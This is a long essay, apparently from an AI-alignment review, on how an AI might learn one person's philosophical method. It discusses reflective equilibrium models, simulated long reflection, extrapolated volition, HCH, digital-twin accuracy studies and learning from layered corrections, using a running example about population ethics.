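Philosophers may also be unable to understand philosophical method before they have solved particular problems. One commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* argued that people would have to know a great deal about a hard philosophical problem, or others like it, before they could believe that a certain program would solve it. The commenter expected philosophers to make progress on many particular problems first, then notice that a few techniques had produced most of the solutions, and then find reasons to trust those techniques elsewhere. Dai answered that an AI with a good decision theory might solve a complicated decision problem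 that its designers hardly understood. That is true, but it assumes that the designers already have a decision theory they trust. For an AI learning from one person, the commenter's order seems more practical, because the AI can at least find problems that the person considers solved.

### Extending "positive conscious experience"

Dai gave an example of the need for philosophy when he commented on Armstrong's research agenda. Some of his partial preferences amount to valuing positive conscious experiences. Armstrong's procedure would have to turn them into a preference over all possible worlds, so the AI would need to determine whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind having such an experience. Dai had no idea how to do that and could not see how standard machine learning would. He wrote that people seem to extend such concepts by doing philosophy, so a better understanding of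 what they are doing might let someone program or teach an AI to do it.

Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet do this. He thought the problem belonged in the part of his agenda on symbol grounding, which means connecting a person's concepts to what they refer to in the world. He would do this largely through each concept's web of connotations, the other ideas the person associates with it.

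A dog greeting its owner has most of the features people associate with happy experience. Its brain is broadly like ours, it seeks out what it likes, and it looks pleased. A bee has fewer. A learning algorithm that receives a reward signal has perhaps one, since it learns to repeat whatever led to the reward. An AI could measure every feature accurately and still not know which of them the concept of happy experience depends on.

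Dai doesn't yet have a verdict on the algorithm for the AI to predict. Copying his method would help if the method eventually produced an answer. But if he wants to value the systems that really are conscious, the AI has to judge whether the arguments about consciousness are good.

People who think hard about those arguments judge them very differently. Commenters under Dai's post argued at length, without ever agreeing, about Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen red. The question is whether she learns something when she first sees it, and therefore whether physical facts leave something out. One commenter thought her case no more mysterious than that of someone who has read all about bicycles but can't ride one. Another replied that riding is a skill, whereas Mary lacks knowledge, and that nobody has to undergo nuclear fusion to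 understand it.

Another commenter pointed out a circularity. They would like an AI to solve the problem of consciousness, but to make the AI safe they would have to specify human values, which would require saying something about consciousness. Any assumption they started with would probably affect the AI's answer.

### How far an explicit method reaches

The best-known explicit method in ethics is reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman described the basic idea when discussing how people justify rules of inference, and John Rawls developed it as a method for thinking about justice. A person starts with some commitments about a topic, looks for principles that systematise them, and adjusts both until they fit together. Norman Daniels defended a wide version that also includes background theories, which might include a theory of what persons are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective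 Equilibrium* quotes Rawls's remark that people have considered judgments at every level of generality, from particular situations up to abstract conditions on moral theories. So Ines's view that a moral theory should be simple can be one of her commitments, alongside her horror at the vast population.

Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, take the method's popularity as a sign that it matches how many philosophers are inclined to work. Critics have complained that it is too vague to be any use. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answered them by building a version that a computer can run. They represent a topic as a fixed list of sentences with fixed logical relations. A person's position consists of the sentences they accept, which are their commitments, and a consistent theory made up of principles from the same list. They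 score each position in three ways:

- *Account* measures how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. A position loses points for commitments that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and for implications that the person does not accept.
- *Systematicity* is higher when the theory has fewer principles and more implications.
- *Faithfulness* measures how many of the original commitments survive. Adding new ones costs nothing.

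The overall score is

*Z* = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness,

where the three weights add up to 1. The computer finds the best theory for the present commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats these steps until nothing changes.

In one of their examples, a person starts with five commitments. Each of two rival principles implies three of them and contradicts one of the others. With weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10, the person first adopts a principle together with one leftover commitment, then drops the leftover for simplicity, and ends up believing only what follows from the principle. Either principle would do equally well, and the computer's random choices determine which one the person adopts. An AI that used this procedure for a philosopher could therefore settle an important question at random.

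The weights can matter even more. Suppose Ines starts with her verdict that the vast population is not better than the small one, some related verdicts, and the two steps that lead to the repugnant conclusion. She could adopt the total view, on which the best population is the one with the most total well-being, and give up the verdicts. She could adopt a threshold view, on which adding a person improves the world only if their life is well above barely worth living, and give up the first step. Or she could keep all her commitments, although no consistent theory fits them. The table below gives each option invented scores for account, systematicity and faithfulness. Each of the last three columns combines these scores using a different set of weights, listed in the same order.

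| Position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | **0.875** | 0.725 | 0.490 |
| Threshold view | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.750 | **0.775** | 0.710 |
| No change | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.420 | 0.620 | **0.800** |

The winner depends on the weights. The total view beats the threshold view when the weight on systematicity exceeds four-thirds of the weight on faithfulness. Leaving everything alone wins when the weight on faithfulness exceeds 4/7 (about 0.57). Beisbart and colleagues would not call that result a reflective equilibrium, because they also require the theory and the commitments to be consistent with each other.

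So the AI cannot use this method to find out what Ines should think about population until it knows how much weight to give her first reactions relative to simplicity. These weights are meta-preferences because they concern how she wants to revise her values. Beisbart and colleagues consider several ways of setting them. The method itself might require particular weights, the weights might depend on the topic, or each person might choose their own. They also note that an observer could fit the weights to how someone has actually changed their mind.

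An AI could do this with Ines's published work, which would help it copy her method. But she may think she has been too loyal to her first impressions, in which case the weights she has used are not the ones she endorses. Using reflective equilibrium to choose the weights would require weights for that choice. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* argued that this kind of circularity can be harmless, because people can use an early version of a theory to build a better one, much as programmers use an early compiler to compile its successor. That may work, but the starting point could still matter a lot. Someone who begins with a weight of 0.7 on faithfulness has a reason to keep it there, since changing it would be less faithful.

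The method also cannot evaluate arguments that are not on the list. In Dai's terms, it evaluates ideas but does not propose any, and its weights stay the same however much the person has learned. Somebody has to supply the sentences and decide which follow from which. Much progress in population ethics has come from people finding principles and cases that nobody had considered. *infinitude spreads* gives a more general reason to expect gaps. It argues that the question of how to do mathematics is inexhaustible, and that the question of how to think is therefore inexhaustible too. If that is right, designers will never have a complete method to program.

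Even so, an explicit method could be useful to Ines. An AI could use the table to show her that her view about the vast population depends mainly on how she weighs simplicity against her first reactions, and leave her to decide what to believe. She might find that trade-off easier to think about than another argument about the populations themselves.

### Whether careful people converge

If careful reasoners all reached the same position, the AI would not need to know Ines's weights, because any competent philosopher's would do. The evidence gives little reason to expect this. Beisbart and colleagues ran their procedure from 500 random sets of commitments, and 95% of the runs ended in a position with the highest available score. When they instead varied the weights at random, using the starting commitments from their examples, 88% did. So a single thinker will usually reach a position that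 is best by their own weights, but that position may be a poor one for somebody with other weights or starting commitments.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled a community of such reasoners. Although they guaranteed that each reasoner would reach an equilibrium and placed many constraints on how the reasoners deliberated, they found it surprisingly difficult to get the community to converge on a small number of positions. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, also studied the method numerically. Simulations like these can show where a set of weights leads, but researchers need some prior idea of what good philosophy should achieve before they can call one set better than another.

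Philosophers disagree about method as well as results. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both it and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that you would take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000. But the predictor has already acted, so whatever the closed box contains, taking both gets you $1,000 more. Both sides understand the arithmetic but disagree about what a decision is supposed to achieve.

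Dai says that philosophers split roughly half and half on Newcomb's problem, and he cites the popularity of taking both boxes as evidence that people do a lot of bad philosophy and often can't recognise good philosophy. A philosopher who takes both boxes could say the same about him. An AI that learned its standard for good philosophy from the whole profession would have to take a side or average the two, and neither would suit a person who had thought about the problem and reached a firm view.

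This disagreement does not prove that there is no right answer. *The Fundamental Problem of Philosophy* describes how physics, biology and other subjects separated from philosophy as they acquired established methods. The questions that remained were those without an agreed method, so looking only at present-day philosophy leads people to underestimate how often philosophical work has ended in agreement. Agreement can also be mistaken. One of Dai's commenters gave the example of knowledge, which by the commenter's count philosophers defined as justified true belief for some 2,300 years, until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples. An AI trained only on philosophy from before Gettier would have found a strong consensus on this definition and no sign of a problem with it.

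### If there is no correct way to do philosophy

One commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* suspected that there is no correct way to do philosophy. If so, an AI cannot give anyone the right answer by a standard independent of people, and learning the person's own standard becomes more important. A very capable AI might discover a uniquely correct method on its own, but if Ines's method were only one of many equally permissible methods, the AI would have no reason to arrive at hers.

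Another commenter made the same point about AI in general. Intelligence does not determine a mind's final goals, and it may not determine its starting probabilities or decision theory either. If so, developers would need a way to make an AI do philosophy as they would want. A third commenter concluded that people should work out which approaches they endorse before they delegate to agents smarter than themselves. Someone else disagreed, expecting almost any capable mind to develop simple, widely useful concepts and the ability to reason about them. That may well be true of logic and much of probability theory, but it is hard to see why it would be true of the weight Ines puts on her first reactions.

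A different objection came from a commenter who suspected that Dai had mistaken indecision between incompatible ways of reasoning for uncertainty about a question with an objective answer. The two can feel much alike. In the commenter's view, some philosophers use concepts that will always be obscure, such as objective right and wrong, while others insist on clear questions. The commenter thought that nobody can discover which approach is correct and that Dai should simply pick one.

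A commenter who thinks of philosophy as the analysis of concepts suggested that the two answers to Newcomb's problem may answer different questions. Taking both boxes might be the most useful act in the situation, while taking one might be what the most useful general decision procedure would recommend. If that is the whole dispute, further argument about which answer is correct will be wasted, although the person facing the boxes still has to choose.

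An AI acting for Ines has to know whether she is uncertain about a fact or undecided. Suppose she cannot say whether her weight on faithfulness should be 0.2 or 0.4, and her weight on account stays at 0.35. On the invented scores, 0.2 leads to the total view and 0.4 to the threshold view. If she is uncertain about a fact, the AI should look for arguments, and could meanwhile give each view some probability. If she is undecided, there is nothing for the AI to find, and she has to make up her mind. But philosophers dispute whether questions like this have correct answers, and anyone who advises picking an approach takes a side in that dispute. Even if the commenter is right about Dai, the AI would still have to make a metaphilosophical judgment about Ines.

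The same commenter was optimistic about letting alignment researchers label the training examples, because the commenter favours anti-realist reasoning and thought most prominent alignment researchers reason that way too. For the same reason, a moral realist would be less likely to welcome the result.

### Whether metaphilosophy is too broad, and whether a rough version would do

The commenter who doubted that philosophy has a correct method also thought metaphilosophy was hopelessly broad, since anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem will arrive at it. In their experience, people reason badly over long abstract chains unless they have regular contact with reality, and building a company or an institution would clear up more confusion than thinking in isolation. Dai asked which philosophical questions building one would clarify.

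Somebody else suggested a possible mechanism to Dai, in which people learn rules of thumb where they get feedback and then try them on philosophy. In the Dutch book argument, for example, a bookmaker is certain to profit from someone's inconsistent odds, and philosophers use this to show what is wrong with inconsistent beliefs. Socrates argued about virtue by comparing it with health and strength. The further philosophers get from the situations where they tested their rules, the larger their errors are likely to be. Dai replied that this did not fit how he had reached his own ideas. It doesn't help much with Ines's problem either, because she could never learn from experience that she had been wrong about the vast population.

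An AI acting for one person has a narrower task than solving metaphilosophy for everyone, a project that can fairly be criticized as too broad. The AI has to know how Ines would want to handle the questions her values depend on, such as how much a strong reaction should count, whether to trust arguments that involve enormous numbers, and what to infer when careful people disagree with her. That list may grow as she thinks, but it does not include every philosophical problem.

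A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* proposed an approach that doesn't need a full account of philosophical reasoning. Researchers would build better and better models of that reasoning, and compare them with one another and with human reasoning the models had not seen. They would then act only in ways that most of the models rated as acceptable and not disastrous. Dai thought this approach could easily miss errors, because the models might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody has yet recognised. He considered it much riskier than understanding philosophy properly, or than giving a group of the best researchers and philosophers a safe place to work without time pressure. Agreement among the models would also be weaker evidence than it looked if they had all learned from the same philosophers.

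The proposal is close to Armstrong's standard of adequacy, and for many people it would be enough. Most of them have no settled wish to follow philosophical arguments wherever they lead, and would be happy with an AI that avoided disasters and respected what they care about. It might even be enough for Ines in most of her life. But the total view and the threshold view could both pass as acceptable, since each has serious philosophers who defend it, and the two views differ on which population is better. An AI that knew only that neither view was disastrous would have no way to choose between them for her.

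## Computing what the person would conclude after long reflection

An AI might not need to know how Ines tells good arguments from bad if it could work out what she would eventually conclude. It could simulate her studying population ethics for several centuries and act on whatever she believed at the end. Armstrong's suggestion of simulating MacAskill until he is satisfied is an example of this approach. Armstrong also suggests searching for a description of metaphilosophy that MacAskill would accept, but this selects for persuasiveness, so it may not be a shortcut to the same answer.

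### Running the reflection or searching for a yes

In the simulation, MacAskill decides what to read, thinks of objections in his own time and stops when he is satisfied. The search instead has the AI decide what to show him, and the AI only needs him to agree.

A large search finds the arguments that a model of Ines overrates. Searching for a description of philosophical method that MacAskill would accept would similarly find unsound ones that he would mistakenly accept, even if the AI predicted him perfectly. Suppose ten out of a million descriptions are sound, and he would accept nine of those, along with one in every 1,000 unsound ones because they flatter him, read beautifully, or hide their mistakes well. If the AI picked at random from the descriptions he would accept, the chance of getting a sound one would be under 1%. Picking the one he would accept most eagerly would probably be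 worse, since a sound account of philosophy is likely to include things he would rather not hear.

It is hard to say which kinds of persuasion the AI should exclude. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He could see this as brainwashing or as the effect of a more compelling vision of life, and after reading the novel he would take the second view. One test would exclude any technique that could have convinced him of anything, as a gifted orator's might. This test would allow the novel, which works only because of what it says. But it would reject people's love for their home towns, because they would have come to love a different town if they had grown up there.

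The simulated MacAskill can be fooled too, but he meets far fewer ideas, and nobody has chosen them for their effect on him. He loses this advantage if his simulated world includes an assistant that will search for convincing arguments when he asks.

### Designs for one person

Philosophers worked on versions of this idea before anyone proposed it for AI. Peter Railton argued in 1986 that a person's good is what a fully and vividly informed version of them, free of errors in reasoning, would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, but is dehydrated and would benefit more from clear fluids. If Lonnie knew this, he would want his actual self to want the clear fluids. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith held that people have reason to do what their fully rational selves would want them to do in their actual circumstances. Becoming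 fully rational includes making one's desires more coherent, and Smith expected the desires of fully rational people to converge.

The advice is easy to trust when the advisor knows only one fact that Lonnie doesn't. David Sobel objected in 1994 that a fully informed advisor would have to know what each possible life is like from the inside. Some lives depend on ignorance of the alternatives, so an advisor who knew the alternatives could not experience those lives as the person living them would. If the advisor sampled lives one after another, the earlier ones would affect how the advisor experienced the later ones. Sobel also considered an advisor who forgets each life before starting the next and remembers them all at the end, but he doubted that this would give the advisor a single point of view for comparing them. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that learning so much would change a person's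 character, so the actual person might have no reason to accept the advisor's verdicts. A theorist could list the traits that the advisor must keep, but choosing them requires judging what makes someone a good advisor.

Carlsmith pictures the advisor as a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world is patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines. The patterns are probably not conscious, and the advisor can explain their appeal only by comparing them to happiness and abstract jazz. The alternative is a world of happy puppies, whose appeal Carlsmith can already see. He cannot tell whether the advisor has discovered something precious or simply become an alien. Ines would face the same question if a version of her who had weighed every argument about population told her to prefer the vast population but could not explain why.

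Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, measures how far an extrapolation has gone by how hard it would be to explain to the person. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he wrongly believes it contains a diamond. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is for box B, and that the distance is short because Fred would readily agree. He then asks what code Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, would want an AI to have. Fred would need years of education to answer, different possible Freds would write different code, and today's Fred might not recognise any of it.

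Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability "spread" and internal contradiction "muddle". When there is too much of either, the AI should leave the question pending, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. The programmers also have to choose an initial definition of extrapolation, which can then revise itself. Yudkowsky thinks different reasonable initial definitions might lead to different final ones, each best by its own criterion, and he accepts this as long as people end up somewhere nice to live. Ines might not accept it, since one initial definition could give her the total view and another the threshold view.

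Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate humanity as a whole. He thought it was a mistake to start with separate individuals, because nobody could later correct the rules for how they interact. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) proposes a design that needs only one person. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises it, designers build a mathematical model of one human brain and specify an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's utility function is the one the brain comes up with. Christiano did not consider this an adequate way to control an AI, but he thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

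*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the resulting definition to "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)", which is easy to define and hard to compute. The hope is that an AI could approximate the answer without running the whole simulation. Mathematicians can approximate the number of primes because, by the prime number theorem, roughly one in every 9 × 10²⁹ numbers below that limit is prime. There is no comparable theorem for predicting what philosophers will conclude. An AI that skipped the simulation would have to work out which arguments Ines would meet and how she would judge them, so it would have to do much of the philosophy that the simulated Ines was meant to do.

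A later design by the same researcher, HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), replaces one long reflection with many short ones. Ines might get an hour to answer a question and could pass parts of it to copies of herself, who would also get an hour each and could do the same. If each copy asked ten questions and the tree went six levels below the first Ines, 1,111,111 copies would do about 127 years of work, though none would think for more than an hour. Lukas Gloor notes in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* that the copies might follow an overseer's manual. Whoever wrote the manual would decide how to divide up a philosophical question.

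Since every copy starts fresh, none of them can go mad or lose interest over the centuries, or learn from a long career. A copy with an hour to think could read a report of how a philosophical move had failed, but she might find it less convincing than making the mistake herself.

| Design | Who chooses the conditions of reflection | When the reflection stops |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal advisor | The philosopher who states the theory | The theory describes an advisor who is already fully informed, so it needs no stopping rule |
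| Extrapolated volition | The programmers at first, then the extrapolated person | The partly extrapolated person decides how much further to go, unless the AI halts because the result is too chaotic |
| Indirect normativity | The designers, who specify the environment | When the simulated thinker produces a utility function |
| HCH | The designers, who set each copy's time, tools and instructions | When the first copy answers |

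### Drift

The longer a reflection lasts, the more chances it has to go wrong. Suppose that at each step Ines has a 0.1% chance of adopting an error that she will never undo. The chance that she avoids such an error for 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so she has about a 63% chance of making one. To lower that chance to 5%, she would need an error rate of about one in 20,000 per step.

The danger comes mainly from errors that prevent their own correction. If Ines made correctable mistakes just as often, with a 10% chance of correcting each one at every later step, she would be in error only about 1% of the time, however long she continued.

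In Gloor's examples, someone who asks for an experiment to learn about different kinds of pleasure might spend centuries in pleasure simulations and forget their other ideals. They might also find the environment so strange that they break down, or impulsively lock in some values to end the process. An opinion can also disrupt reflection. If Ines became convinced that only simple theories deserve serious consideration, she would stop reading the objections that might have changed her mind.

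This calculation assumes that someone can identify the errors. Carlsmith describes a machine that produces bliss, whose users regularly come to regard time in it as the highest good. The machine rewards their brains strongly, but in the same way as travel or romantic love. Someone who has never used it might think the users are addicts who endorse their addiction, while the users would say they had learned how good the experience is. An AI that measured drift by how far people had moved from their original opinions would count every moral discovery as drift. An AI that asked people at the end whether they had gone wrong would find very little drift, because most of them would approve of their new views.

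### Path dependence

Even if Ines avoids errors of this kind, her conclusion might depend on the order in which she heard the arguments. Gloor mentions that this could happen if people become more attached to their principles each time they bring everything they know into equilibrium.

Suppose the best argument for the total view has a force of 8, and the best argument for the threshold view has a force of 6. Ines accepts the first argument she hears. Once she has settled on its conclusion, she changes her mind only if a new argument's force exceeds the first one's by more than 3. If she hears the argument for the total view first, she keeps that view, because the other argument would need a force above 11. If she hears the argument for the threshold view first, she keeps that view, because the stronger argument would still need a force above 9. Her final view therefore depends on which of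 the two arguments she hears first.

If settling added only 1, she would reach the total view in either order. In this example, the order matters when the attachment she gains is at least as large as the difference in force between the arguments. So it is most likely to matter when the arguments are close in force, which is when a thinker most needs long reflection.

More information would not necessarily help. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of Yudkowsky's proposal, has people think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, but they would still have to consider them in some order. Removing Ines's attachment to her conclusions would make the order irrelevant in this example. But some attachment is useful, because it keeps a philosopher working on a position long enough to see whether it can answer objections. How much attachment is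 reasonable is a question about philosophical method, which the simulation was supposed to spare the AI from answering.

### Who sets up the reflection

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a world as how good the article's author would judge that world to be "after an idealized process of reflection". Carlsmith considers three ways to decide which process counts as ideal.

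Full information is the most promising candidate for a process that is best regardless of the person, because it would leave the person nothing in the world to discover. But if Ines cannot learn from facts what to want for its own sake, she could know all of them and still not know how much weight to give simplicity. Designers who add other requirements, such as having her reflect in a calm mood, are already taking a view about good judgment.

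Designers could also use the process that the person currently favours. But Ines may be as undecided about the process as she is about population. If she does favour one, the designers would be treating her opinion about it as infallible while letting the process overturn all her other beliefs. People don't treat their methods this way. A philosopher who learned that her method would make her give up something she cherished might well conclude that the method was at fault.

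The remaining option is to use the process that an idealised version of the person would choose, but someone would first have to decide how to idealise them. Requiring the process to approve of itself doesn't help much. A person brainwashed into wanting only paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing for giving them that goal. Adding more supervision doesn't settle the question either. If ten copies of Carlsmith think for 1,000 years and another ten check every step, he can still ask why there aren't 100 copies, or why nobody checks the second ten.

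Carlsmith concludes that people cannot discover all their values by asking what another version of themselves would think, and that at some point they have to choose. He would treat his hypothetical selves as advisors he can trust to different degrees, and he thinks he could reject their advice even if they all agreed.

Gloor reaches a similar conclusion by trying to design a good environment for reflection. His favourite is a comfortable place to think, with an AI advisor, simulated conversations with philosophers, and experiments on copies of oneself. The person reflecting there still has many decisions to make. Years alone could distort their thinking, but companions would influence it. They could enhance their intelligence, but they might not trust the person they became. With no poverty or illness to deal with, they might lose the urgency that makes some people devote their lives to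 helping others. The AI advisor cannot be completely neutral, because doing philosophy requires some method.

Gloor argues from this that people who are qualified to make all these decisions before they reflect may also be qualified to form some moral convictions. Ines has thought about population ethics for years but has never designed a virtual world for changing her own mind, so she might reasonably trust her judgment more on population ethics. She could still leave the question to her simulated self, but she would then be committing to trust the procedure over her moral intuitions. Gloor doesn't think either early conviction or open-minded reflection is best for everyone, and he thinks both extremes are unwise for most people.

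A commenter replied that they were too confused about consciousness and other relevant questions to form convictions safely now. They hoped to use technologies that would make them more intelligent, and asked what would stop a persuasive argument from overturning anything they decided today. Gloor answered that he uses "conviction" to mean little more than a view one is very confident of keeping, and that people can sometimes change such views. This is a good answer for someone whose main uncertainty is about themselves, but it is less reassuring for someone who thinks that better science or philosophy will show that they have been asking the wrong questions. Gloor agrees that such a person has a good reason to wait.

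Letting each person choose the conditions for their own reflection avoids imposing a designer's method on them, but some people would choose badly by almost anyone else's standard. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* suggests that many people play status games that make them want to keep their moral views from changing through further reflection. An AI that accepted their choice would lock in those views. To overrule these people, it would need a reason to think they were wrong about how to reflect.

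Carlsmith's and Gloor's arguments are strongest against the view that idealised reflection makes things valuable. If moral realism is true, a good reflection process is one that finds the moral facts, so different good processes should agree. But designers would still have to know which processes find those facts before relying on the results.

### Several runs, convergence and interruption

Designers could run several reflections and take a vote among their conclusions. With the error rate assumed above, about six out of ten independent runs would go permanently wrong within 1,000 steps. If those six all reached different conclusions and the other four agreed, the right answer would win with four votes. If one seductive argument misled all six, its conclusion would win. Designers would have to examine the arguments and judge which ones were good, because they couldn't tell these situations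 apart by counting votes.

They would also have to decide what to vary between runs, which means deciding which influences on a person's thinking are irrelevant. Gloor's environment would let a person see what they would value if they had met effective altruists in San Francisco instead of Oxford, or had read a particular blog before the philosopher Derek Parfit instead of after him. Ines would probably agree that the order of her reading should make no difference. But she might not want to count the votes of versions of herself who grew up with different parents, since she may think her upbringing taught her something.

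A second safeguard is to continue until the results stop changing and the runs agree, but this can fail because a dogma can also be stable. After 10,000 steps with the same error rate, more than 99.99% of runs would have gone permanently wrong, and if they had all settled on the same error, the designers would see almost perfect agreement. Carlsmith raises the possibility of an idea that takes over every version of him on the way to full information. Designers need some reason to believe that the runs were responding to good arguments before they count agreement as a good sign.

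Agreement on what to avoid may be easier to trust. Carlsmith thinks that hardly any of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, even if they disagreed about nearly everything else. Yudkowsky would likewise make it easier for people's distant future selves to forbid things than to demand them. An 80% chance that those selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, would be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill everyone's lives with them. This rule would protect Ines from some disasters. But when the AI has to choose between her two populations, doing nothing may also favour one of them, and the AI can't work out from the rule when that is acceptable.

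A third reply is to let the real person watch the reflection and interrupt it. Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the final outcome and answer only yes or no. He also asked whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. He says even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If Ines stopped the simulation whenever its conclusions horrified her, she could never learn from it that her horror at the vast population was a mistake.

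She could instead approve the reflection one step at a time, as long as each one made sense to her. She would then understand the reasoning, but 1,000 steps that each seemed reasonable could still lead her to a conclusion she would have rejected if it had been proposed directly. An AI that treated her approval of each step as approval of the result would be siding with philosophers who accept an intolerable conclusion when the steps to it seem sound, against those who go back and reject a premise.

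Ines might do better to judge only the conditions of the reflection. She could interrupt if her simulated self became lonely, addicted or afraid of her companions, and let her continue if she was merely reaching unwelcome conclusions. People probably agree more about what spoils thinking than about population ethics, so this seems the most promising form of interruption. But if, for example, the simulated Ines spent five years reading only defenders of the total view, the real Ines would still find it hard to decide whether her simulated self had become biased or had finally taken the time to understand them.

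## Training a model on the person's writing and corrections

An AI needs a model of Ines whether it is simulating her for centuries or predicting what she would make of one argument. Developers could train a model to imitate her writing, or they could let her correct a model's answers and the reasoning behind them. Neither method requires anyone to write down how she does philosophy.

### Imitating a philosopher

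In the best-known attempt to imitate a philosopher, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser further trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on the works of Daniel Dennett. They put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model, then asked 425 people to pick out Dennett's answer to each question from a list that also included four of the model's answers. According to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023), 25 experts on Dennett's work chose correctly 51% of the time. People with no background in philosophy did little better than the 20% expected from guessing.

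If experts guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise Dennett's answer, their 51% score means they recognised about 39% of his answers. That is a low rate for people who know his work well, and GPT-3 is very weak by present standards. The review *From Text to Discovery* (2026) concludes from such results that language models can convincingly replicate philosophical reasoning, especially to non-specialists. But the participants judged which answer Dennett wrote, and a model can pass that test by copying his tone and favourite examples.

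A model can also sound like Dennett without its answers expressing a settled view. If two of the model's four answers to a question contradicted each other, both might pass for his, but at most one could be what he thought. The test didn't measure how Dennett would have responded to a good objection that was new to him, which is what a reflective thinker cares about most.

A model trained on someone's writing also reflects their past views. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) notes that language models mostly reflect the distribution of views in their training text, although developers can make them more current with further training or by letting them look up newer material. If Ines had defended the total view in ten early papers and criticised it in three later ones, a model that learned from all 13 without their dates might well defend it on her behalf.

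### Copies of ordinary people

Researchers have since built language-model copies of many specific people, often called digital twins, and tested whether each copy answers new questions as the person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports results from Park and colleagues, who divided each copy's accuracy by the rate at which the person repeated their own answers two weeks later. A score of 1 means that the copy predicts the person's answers as well as their own earlier answers do. On the General Social Survey, which measures American attitudes, copies built from interviews scored 0.83, and adding survey data raised this to 0.86. Copies that had only demographic information scored 0.74. Scores were lower on economic games, at 0.66.

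Another project, Twin-2K-500, collected more than 500 answers from each participant. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that its basic copies were 71.7% accurate, or about 87.7% as accurate as people are at repeating their own answers. The copies reproduced about half of the behavioural effects the researchers looked for.

Much of this accuracy may have little to do with the individual. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), copies given a person's full record scored 0.748 and copies given only demographic information scored 0.746, a difference that could easily be chance. The scoring is also lenient. If people's answers were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that always answered 0.5 would be wrong by 0.25 on average and would score 0.75 without using any information about people. Real answers are not spread so evenly, so the comparison is rough.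 The full record did make the copies' answers correlate better with people's, but the correlation remained modest and the copies' answers varied too little.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses a measure that can detect this flattening. It compares the size and direction of a copy's error with the person's true answer. A model that always answers 0.5, for example, overestimates low answers and underestimates high ones. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) looks separately at people with unusually high or low scores on personality traits, and concludes that a low average error is not evidence that a model has captured an individual. In many of its tests, the models' predictions stayed close to what they would have predicted for people in general. GPT-4 gave the clearest exceptions, but only for some traits.

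An AI acting for Ines needs to know where she disagrees with her colleagues. Suppose she agrees with the typical philosopher on 90 questions out of 100. A model of the typical philosopher scores 90% but gets all ten of her distinctive answers wrong. A model that gets eight of those ten right but makes ten mistakes on the other 90 scores 88%. Developers who compared only accuracy would choose the first model, although the second has learned far more about her.

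### Correcting answers, interpretations and reasoning

Even an accurate copy of a person reproduces habits that the person would disown. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski proposes an alternative way to teach a system from people who are sometimes wrong. He uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, roughly what people have in mind when they say "should". He thinks norms come out of complex negotiation between people, so they need not come from maximising anything. Jérémy, who reviewed the proposal with two colleagues, distinguishes it from imitation learning, which copies what people do, and from value learning, which tries to find out what they value.

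When developers train a language model on human ratings, they usually fit a scoring rule to the ratings and then train the model to score well. Any mistake in the rule becomes part of what the model aims at, and matters more the harder the model is trained. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski's follow-up, observes that developers have no perfect scoring rule. He proposes treating no level of feedback as final. A person can correct the system's answer, its interpretation of an earlier correction, or the reasoning that produced both, and any of these corrections can itself be mistaken.

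Suppose Ines is training a model and asks it about a charity that must choose between two projects. One will certainly save five lives, and the other has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving ten billion. The model recommends the long shot because it saves ten lives on average. Ines tells it the answer is wrong.

The model infers that Ines ignores very small probabilities. She later asks about a car part that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing each driver. Ten million people drive the car, so about ten of them would die, but the model's answer is that the manufacturer can leave the part alone. Ines then corrects the model's interpretation of her earlier statement. She objected to the one-in-a-billion figure because nobody had any evidence for it, not because it was small. Engineers, by contrast, had measured the risk from the car part.

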